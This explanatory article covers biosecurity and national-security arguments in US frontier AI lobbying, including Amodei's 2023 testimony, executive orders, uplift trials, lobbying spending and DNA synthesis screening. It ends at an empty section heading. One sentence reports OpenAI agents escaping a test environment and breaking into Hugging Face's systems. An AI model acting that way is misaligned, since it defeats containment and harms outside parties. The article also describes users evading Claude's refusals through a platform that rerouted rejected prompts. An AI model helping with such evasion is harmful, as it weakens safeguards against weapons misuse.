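# Catastrophic-misuse and national-security arguments in frontier AI lobbying and legislation

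## What the arguments are and who makes them

Since 2023, companies, investors, advocacy groups and officials in the United States have argued over whether government should regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Lawmakers often define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Much of the argument has been about national security. Supporters of regulation warn that a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, while opponents warn that regulation would let China take the lead. Legislators in the European Union and the United Kingdom have heard the same claims, but the dispute is centred on Washington and the American state capitals.

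### The four arguments

The biological argument is that a model could guide a person without specialist training through work that now takes an expert. It is part of a wider worry about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use, such as internet search. People who make the biological argument usually want developers to test models before release. Some also want limits on open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of these models, so the developer cannot withdraw one after finding a danger in it.

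The cyberattack argument is similar. A model that finds software flaws can help the software's owner fix them or an intruder exploit them, and people who make this argument tend to ask for early government access and a restricted release. Recent American laws and bills group such harms under the term "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from listed causes, measured in people harmed and dollars lost.

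People who cite the race with China usually argue against regulation. They say rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on, so Congress should hold back and also stop the states from acting. It could stop them through preemption, the override of state law by federal law.

The last argument treats foreign technology as a danger in itself. It covers both the spread of Chinese models in the United States and the sale of American chips to China. Some of the Chinese models' makers are accused of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The US government limits the chip sales through export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals.

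### The testimony and the order of 2023

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made most of these arguments to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). He sorted the risks of AI by when they would arrive, with bias, privacy and misinformation already present and loss of control over autonomous systems furthest off. He asked the senators to look at a risk he placed two to three years away, the misuse of models for large-scale destruction, above all in biology.

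Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had run with biosecurity experts. He said some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that can't be found with a search engine or in a textbook, and the study tested whether models could provide it. The models of 2023 could do so for some steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He estimated that the number of chips used for training was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, his figures imply that effective computing power was growing by a factor of roughly six to twenty each year. If these trends continued and nobody put guardrails in place, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

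The growth figures in this forecast measure what goes into a model, and the forecast extrapolated from them to skill at biology. It concerned what models could do without safeguards, so the absence of an attack by July 2026, when the three years ran out, does not by itself refute it.

Senators of both parties reacted with alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Amodei had asked them for security along the whole supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on company servers. He also wanted new models to be required to pass safety tests before release, with national-security tests first, and public money for the science of testing. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. He also cited China in support of regulation, arguing that supply-chain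 controls would give the United States enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead over China.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October, created the category of the "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery of software flaws, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its maker had added safeguards.

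Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a statute for securing supplies needed in national defence, to make developers report to the government. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the trained model from theft, and the results of adversarial tests, including tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds measure the computation used in training, which is at best a proxy for what the finished model can do. Amodei had asked for tests that a model must pass, but the order contained no such requirement.

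Other parts of the AI order covered the screening of synthetic DNA purchases and foreigners who rent American computing power to train large models. The order also committed the administration to civil rights, naming discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as one of 78 items listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He gave reasons concerning diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but none specific to AI.

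### One premise, opposite requests

Trump continued to treat AI as a national security matter after the revocation. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, he wrote that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and that his administration refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber abilities. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, that part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

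Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, and that the White House postponed the signing once before scaling the plan down. Lawyers at Holland & Knight (2026) think the licensing clause was meant to answer concerns about federal review raised during the drafting. The weakness of a voluntary scheme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that if a major developer stays out, the government does not see its models.

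OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had argued from the same premise when it proposed relief from regulation in exchange for collaboration with the government. It made that proposal in March 2025, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). So the premise has supported mandatory tests, a voluntary scheme and a request for lighter rules. These positions rest on different beliefs about how much delay testing would cause, how close China is, and whether companies would cooperate without compulsion. People who argue from national security often leave those beliefs unstated.

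### How to judge such an argument

It helps to ask what the speaker claims, what would have to be true for the claim to hold, what anyone has measured, what the speaker requested, and who gains if the request succeeds. The answers can differ widely in scope, as they did in Amodei's testimony. He warned of a future danger from biological misuse, which assumed that progress would continue and that missing knowledge was what kept attackers from succeeding. Anthropic had found that the models of the day gave partial and unreliable help, but Amodei described the results only in broad terms and offered senators the details in private. His request was much broader than the biology study, since he wanted the required tests to be able to cover bias, privacy and copyright too. A mandate would have bound Anthropic as well, but it already tested its models for such dangers, so complying would probably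 have cost it less than a competitor that did not.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) assess models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. Suppose an open-weight model gives accurate information about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If the same information is on Wikipedia, the model adds nothing by providing it, and the case for restricting the model needs evidence that it helps people cause harm in some other way.

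Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, presents evidence that open models add risk, assesses how easily the added risk can be defended against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that an incomplete analysis may still be correct. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for faked sexual images of real people.

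How much a new open model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened at Columbia, relays advice to compare open models either with closed models or with older technologies. A new open model might add a good deal to what a search engine offers but almost nothing to what a closed competitor already sells, so two honest analysts could reach opposite conclusions if they chose different comparisons.

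The framework also places the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, which favours release when evidence is thin. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative, which have a stake in open release, as well as academics who do not. Those interests are no reason to reject the framework, and its authors concede that it cannot settle a decision to release or account for unforeseen dangers. Its ratings also go out of date. The low rating for software flaws assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

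### The parties and their interests

Anthropic and OpenAI both earn their money mainly by selling access to closed models, but they have asked for different things. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has argued for mandatory tests since the 2023 testimony. OpenAI's lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 covered cybersecurity evaluations, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to Infobae. Limits on open-weight models would burden both companies' cheaper competitors but spare their own main business. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its benefit.

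Google and Microsoft also sell models, as well as the cloud computing other companies use to run theirs, and either could absorb compliance costs that would strain a small firm. Both were lobbying before the current dispute. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that they spent close to their usual amounts in the first half of 2026, about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft. Over the same period, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million.

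Meta makes its money from advertising and released the weights of its Llama models for free, so a rule against open release would affect it directly. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, and export controls determine how much it may sell in China. Its lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and its 2026 spending had already passed that sum by the end of September, according to Infobae.

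Venture investors own shares in many young companies and gain when those companies can launch products without legal delay. The best known in this dispute, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*.

The non-profit groups have no model to sell, but some of their donors come from the industry. Safety groups press for testing, transparency and liability. Open-source advocates, who include both charities and businesses that depend on open models, defend the right to publish weights. Civil-rights groups care most about discrimination by systems already in use, for example in decisions about jobs or housing. Executive Order 14110 had a section on those concerns, but Executive Order 14409 has none. In Congress, a separate bill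 addresses them, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the proposals to require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

### The channels

Testimony leaves the best record because the witness commits to a text that anyone can check later. Written comments to agencies are nearly as good. An agency preparing a rule or plan asks for views, and companies write in to say what they want. Open letters are also public but usually short. Amodei told the senators that he had signed one, alongside the heads of other AI companies and prominent academics, about the threat AI might pose to humanity as a whole.

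Private meetings leave the fewest records but may include the most detailed evidence. Amodei briefed officials on the biology study before his testimony, and he reported that all of them found it disquieting. Nobody outside those meetings could judge whether their concern was justified. Companies also meet with agencies that test their products, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for security risks.

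Much of the lobbying concerns the wording of draft bills. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog organisation POGO, cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. The law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise. POGO put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, while the three companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, so the totals are best treated as approximate. Exame also cautions that a filing that names a bill does not show whether the company supported it, and that spending does not prove the lobbying achieved anything.

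Campaign spending is far larger. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, a network funded by Amodei and other safety advocates and backed in part by Anthropic, put more than $63 million into the 2026 midterm elections by its own count. Its opponent, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million in favour of light federal rules, with backing from Andreessen and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wanted stricter rules, therefore outspent its direct rival, partly with money from Anthropic, a company those rules would bind. This is hard to reconcile with what Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO, that "all of the money" is on the side of no regulation.

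## The bioweapons claim and the evidence for it

In 2023, Amodei warned senators that models might soon supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. His warning depends on several claims. A model has to know the relevant biology. It has to help a novice or a trained person do better than they would with a search engine. That help has to carry over to laboratory work. And someone who wants to cause mass harm has to use the model to do it.

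Researchers have mostly tested these claims one at a time, and a result about one doesn't settle the next. A model can answer exam questions better than a virologist and still give a beginner poor guidance in a laboratory. Researchers have run many written tests of what models know and several trials in which people used models to plan or solve problems, but only one large trial in a laboratory. The most detailed public evidence on intent is Anthropic's reporting about its own users.

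### What the models know

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong and how to fix them, practical knowledge that scientists tend to pick up from experience. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recounts that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

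Scores like these are good evidence that models know the biology, but the older tests have become less useful for measuring how fast that knowledge is growing. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed biology tests at the research institute RAND using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many of the tasks no longer provide new information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that specialists think are relevant to real-world risk. That relevance is still unproven, because a written test can't show what a person would do with the answer.

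Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could also reliably write instructions for relevant laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also quotes the microbiologist Michael Imperiale, who argues that producing a dangerous agent is much harder than following a recipe. Testing whether models help people with the harder part requires human participants.

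### The early trials

Two such trials appeared in January 2024: a RAND red-team study, in which participants play the part of attackers, and an OpenAI trial with 100 people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) places both among the studies of written planning and information retrieval, so they did not test whether a model helps with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added substantially to what people could already do with internet access, which was a reasonable reading for the models of 2023.

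By contrast, Anthropic's May 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 found that novices with the model got further in planning to acquire a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "notable uplift". It contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3. The paper also criticises earlier uplift studies, including Anthropic's, for short time limits and samples of only about eight to ten people. In groups that small, one unusually able participant can shift the average considerably.

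OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025. Hindustan Times explains that the three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. A company that cannot rule out a danger has good reason to act as though it is real, because ignoring a real danger could do far more harm than guarding against one that doesn't exist. But the decision to add safeguards doesn't measure what the models can do, so a lobbyist who cites it as proof that they can help build weapons is claiming more than the companies did.

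### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues ran the first large test of whether a model's help carries over to physical work. Most of the team belong to Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

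Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The task descriptions gave goals but no instructions, and participants had to find out for themselves which materials to use. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured their capabilities without the restrictions on the public versions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't switch to a more favorable one later.

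The five tasks together modelled the production of a virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

This result is too uncertain to show whether models help. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, and if two more in the AI group had done so, that group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues estimate a risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's) of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

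The trial was imprecise because the work was much harder than the researchers and forecasters had expected. The researchers chose the sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. A panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result from such a trial is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

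The researchers later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some positive effect was about 85%. For the core sequence, the estimated multiplier was 1.32.

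This doesn't prove uplift either. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and extends to values at which the models hinder their users. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. They disclose this, but an analysis chosen afterwards deserves less weight than one fixed beforehand. The estimate also assumes that results from one task are informative about the others.

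Participants' progress provides some further evidence that AI helped modestly. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant, though this was one of several comparisons. The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

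The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. At the top of the interval, a ratio of 2.62, the internet group's 6.6% would rise to about 17%, so five novices in six would still have failed. At the central estimate of 1.42, it would rise to about 9%. These figures apply to the models of mid-2025, to people with four hours of training in using them, and to a laboratory already built and stocked by someone else. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for frontier models.

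Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points to a positive trend across the steps, while Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* stresses that success rates in both groups stayed below 8%. Both are accurate summaries of the same numbers, but someone who hears only one will get the wrong impression.

### Why novices did so much better on a computer

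Zhang and colleagues published a study in the same month, February 2026, with what looks like the opposite result. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks that could be done on a computer. The novices answered more than 17% correctly when they could consult several frontier models from 2025, compared with about 5% when they had only the internet.

The study's best-known figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but an odds ratio compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not accuracy. At 5% accuracy the odds are about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives roughly 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose by a factor of about three and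 a half. That is still a large effect, and the interval is well above 1.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. If models had also multiplied the odds of finishing the laboratory sequence by 4.16, about 23% of Hong and colleagues' AI group, or 17 or 18 people, would have succeeded, but only four did. The gap must come largely from differences in the tasks and participants.

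The most obvious reason is that a participant at a computer can submit a model's answer unchanged. In most of the task sets with figures for both, the best model alone outscored novices using models, so the novices may have needed to do little more than pass on a model's answer. Participants in the laboratory had to carry out the advice by hand, and a mistake might show up only days later. They also had to complete every core task to count as a success, while Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately. Scoring many separate answers also gives a more precise estimate than counting a handful of completed sequences.

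The participants differed too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience of testing language models or writing prompts for them, which would help them get better answers. Zhang and colleagues assigned the 47 participants with science backgrounds at random, but the other ten alternated between doing a task with models and doing one without. The study was therefore only partly a randomised controlled trial, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, applies that term to both.

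Models made no clear difference in one of the eight task sets, where the group without them scored 0.582 and the group with them scored 0.534. The researchers had given everyone in this set the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where the models would have helped. If so, much of the uplift comes from finding the right source quickly. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, so its result is weak evidence.

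Zhang and colleagues also infer that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, because 89.6% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. But a participant who didn't mention difficulty may never have encountered a safeguard. The problems were test questions, which companies may not have set out to block, and the finding is weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone who openly asked for help with a weapon.

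### Missing skill or bad advice

The main objection to the bioweapons claim is that making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words, and that a chatbot can't supply manual skill. Olvera also argues that help with one or two steps barely changes the chance of success, because making a weapon requires many steps to succeed one after another. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1% chance.

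The arithmetic is correct, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If a model made one of the seven steps certain, the overall chance would only double, from about 0.8% to 1.6%. If it raised every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to about 8%. Each step would then be 1.4 times as likely to succeed, which is close to Hong and colleagues' central estimate for a typical task. Nobody has shown that models help this evenly, and Olvera thinks they do little for the physical steps, so this example only illustrates why the argument depends on how widely the help is spread. The calculation also assumes that a failure at any step ends the plan, but a patient attacker could try again.

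SecureBio's staff dispute the idea that tacit knowledge is a single barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision or in weeks alone, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months, while learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. It argues that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which large numbers of students learn. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

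The laboratory trial partly supports each side. Well over half of the participants learned to grow cells, including 55% of those with no model to help them, which supports Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected this task to be hard because it relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. But only nine people completed the core sequence in eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, so basic competence was not enough for most of them. The participants also had no teachers, unlike students on degree courses.

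A third possibility is that the models' advice was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study done with Jon Sanders for SecureBio and RAND, followed this up by examining the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. That task begins with a decision that people can make entirely on a computer.

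Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis credited 56 of these with the right choice. Only 12 succeeded, a rate of 21%, so the practical work appeared to have stopped most of them. But many of the 56 had requested several options that included the right one. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had followed an approach that could have worked. Measured against those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part is 41%.

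Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure because participants who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway, and those who chose well may have been more careful in general. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the reassuring reading of the trial. Better models wouldn't help much if lack of manual skill had been the whole problem, but developers can fix wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025 and respond better to badly written questions.

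Only a new trial could show whether this makes a difference in the laboratory. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence on physical work comes from systems more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. Anyone who says that current models do or do not give novices significant help in the laboratory is extrapolating.

### What the studies compare

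Another objection is that both studies from February 2026 compared models with an internet without AI, and had participants avoid even the AI summaries that search engines now show. That comparison shows what AI as a whole adds, but a legislator deciding whether to restrict one new model needs to know its marginal risk over the models already available, which neither study measured.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult a model or a colleague, while the novices had ample time. The result therefore does not establish that a novice with a chatbot is a match for a virologist in general.

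These points suggest that the studies exaggerate the danger, but the studies may also understate it, because neither gave models to trained biologists. Hong and colleagues note that an expert can recognise a bad answer and work out what to ask next, which many of their novices could not do. A model that misleads a beginner may therefore save a specialist weeks of work. There are fewer people with training, but they start much closer to being able to cause harm.

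Specialised models that scientists train on biological data matter here as well as chatbots. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that a Stanford team used one to design a synthetic virus. They also cite researchers from several universities who warned earlier in 2026 that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments. A trial in which students question general-purpose chatbots doesn't measure the risk from these tools, which mainly help people who already have the training.

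### When developers grade themselves

Much of the evidence lawmakers hear comes from the AI companies. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI adds safeguards to models it rates "High" for biology. Each company designs and runs its own tests and decides whether its model has reached the threshold. Outsiders can read the conclusions but have to take them on trust, because they can't repeat the tests. Companies do have a fair reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, as Amodei did when he offered to brief the senators in private.

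Critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger, since alarm makes their products look powerful and supports rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But companies also have a reason to understate it, because a finding of high risk obliges them to add safeguards, which cost money and block some legitimate biologists. Self-grading could therefore bias the results either way, and a company's interest in the results doesn't show which.

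The laboratory trial was a more independent test. The companies whose models it used did not run it, and its methods are public in detail. It still had some ties to the industry, because one of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI developers set up. The other was Sentinel Bio. Each funder had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and the researchers consulted both about the design but did not give them control over it. There is little sign that the industry's money biased the trial towards alarm, since the main result did not support claims of dramatic uplift.

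SecureBio isn't disinterested either, although it doesn't sell frontier models. It developed the Virology Capabilities Test, its staff took part in Zhang and colleagues' study, and other staff have argued publicly that tacit knowledge is a weak defence. Its reanalysis of the laboratory trial is careful, and it states the main limitation. But a small group of organisations produces most of this research, and it would be better if others could check it.

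### The accounts that Anthropic blocked

The last claim, that someone with harmful intent uses a model, is the hardest to study because nobody can run an experiment on it. The evidence has to come from watching real users, which only the companies can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and devotes one part to biology.

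Anthropic found in tests that its models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The safeguards on those models were mainly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. This fits the May 2025 decision, which was based on help for novices. The company treats its current models as more capable, and Bettelheim and Owens report that it released the latest ones with limits on biological questions that someone could misuse.

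The report contains five biological cases, all involving researchers whose work could have served either medicine or weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Two concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen to make it more dangerous, often to study how it might cause a pandemic. In one of them, a user wanted help with a grant proposal. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases and passed its findings to the authorities and other AI companies.

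Anthropic did not accuse any of these researchers of intending harm. It said the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of significant dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern" who routinely got around its access controls. Unlike the lone amateur described in the 2023 testimony, these researchers had scientific training and apparently institutional support, which makes the lack of trials with trained biologists a more serious gap in the evidence.

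Outsiders can't verify most of this, including the links to governments. Anthropic hasn't published the full conversations, so nobody else can judge how useful Claude's answers were or whether the users could have found the same help elsewhere. The company also says it picked the most notable and novel cases across the whole report, so the five can't show how common such use is, and they leave out anyone it failed to detect. A sceptic could say that Anthropic has shown only that scientists use chatbots for science. The company replies that sophisticated users rely on this ambiguity to keep their purposes deniable.

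In the grant proposal case, Anthropic blocked the request and later found that the researchers were using a third-party platform that got around the company's regional restrictions and automatically sent any prompt Claude rejected to another AI model. Whatever the users intended, safeguards at one company do less good if a competitor's model will answer the same question. This is a better argument for common rules for all developers than for trusting any single one, though one country's rules wouldn't reach a model run elsewhere.

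There is no known attack to study, so the inference from greater ability to greater danger rests on expert judgement. Bettelheim and Owens cite an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. Of these, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the likelihood of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures how worried the experts are, and many of them have probably drawn on the same few studies.

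For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the laboratory trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Even people who take the danger seriously, then, expect a large gain in laboratory skill to mean a proportionally smaller increase in risk, and a fivefold gain is well above anything that Hong and colleagues' data support for the models of 2025.

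## What companies have asked for in the name of biosecurity

In 2023 Amodei asked the Senate for rules on AI models that might supply the knowledge to make bioweapons, and in June 2026 he and the heads of rival companies asked Congress for rules on the materials an attacker would have to buy.

### The letter to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, two Washington think tanks, organised the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which the foundation published on its website. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the foundation as conservative-leaning and the institute as nonpartisan. Amodei signed the letter, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang,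 Meta's chief AI officer. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026), which advises Congress, counted 69 signatories in the week the letter appeared, and dozens of others, many of them university biologists, signed.

Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA, and laboratories can order them made to a sequence they choose. The signatories want the law to require sellers to check each order for dangerous sequences, verify that customers are legitimate, and record what they sell. They want similar duties for companies that make synthesis machines. Investigators could use the records to trace a threat to its source even if no single order had looked suspicious. The signatories asked Congress to act in its current session and suggested that states consider their own requirements based on existing guidelines.

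The signatories did not ask for any rules on AI models, such as tests before release or limits on open weights. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", which helps to explain why such a mixed group signed. Sayash Kapoor signed, although his framework for marginal risk puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict open models. So did the head of policy at EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. Some of the group would probably not have signed a demand for limits on models.

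The letter's signatories cite AI mainly as a reason for urgency. They say that models outperform virologists on questions in the virologists' own fields, concede that the evidence about present danger is "genuinely mixed", and see a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. This is a fair account of the trials so far, and more cautious than Amodei's 2023 forecast. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's report was less careful, describing the companies as warning that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, quoted the sentence about knowledge barriers when he wrote to the White House science office three weeks later.

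### How screening works

A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as a text file, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. Before making it, a company that screens orders checks who the customer is and runs the file through software that looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or report it.

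Nucleic acid screening is much older than chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and several synthesis companies formed a consortium in 2009 to agree on voluntary safeguards.

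Screening of DNA orders acts at a later step than a model's safeguards. Safeguards are meant to stop a user from getting dangerous advice, but each developer controls only its own models, as Anthropic's grant-proposal case showed, and users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. A DNA order goes through the same check whichever model the customer consulted, if any. But screening does not stop someone who obtains a pathogen without ordering DNA.

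A buyer could evade screening by dividing an order between several companies so that none of them sees the whole, or by making the DNA in-house on a benchtop machine. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats may also miss a new sequence that does the same harm. This problem could grow as specialised AI models get better at designing sequences, so AI may make screening less effective even as it strengthens the case for it.

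### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

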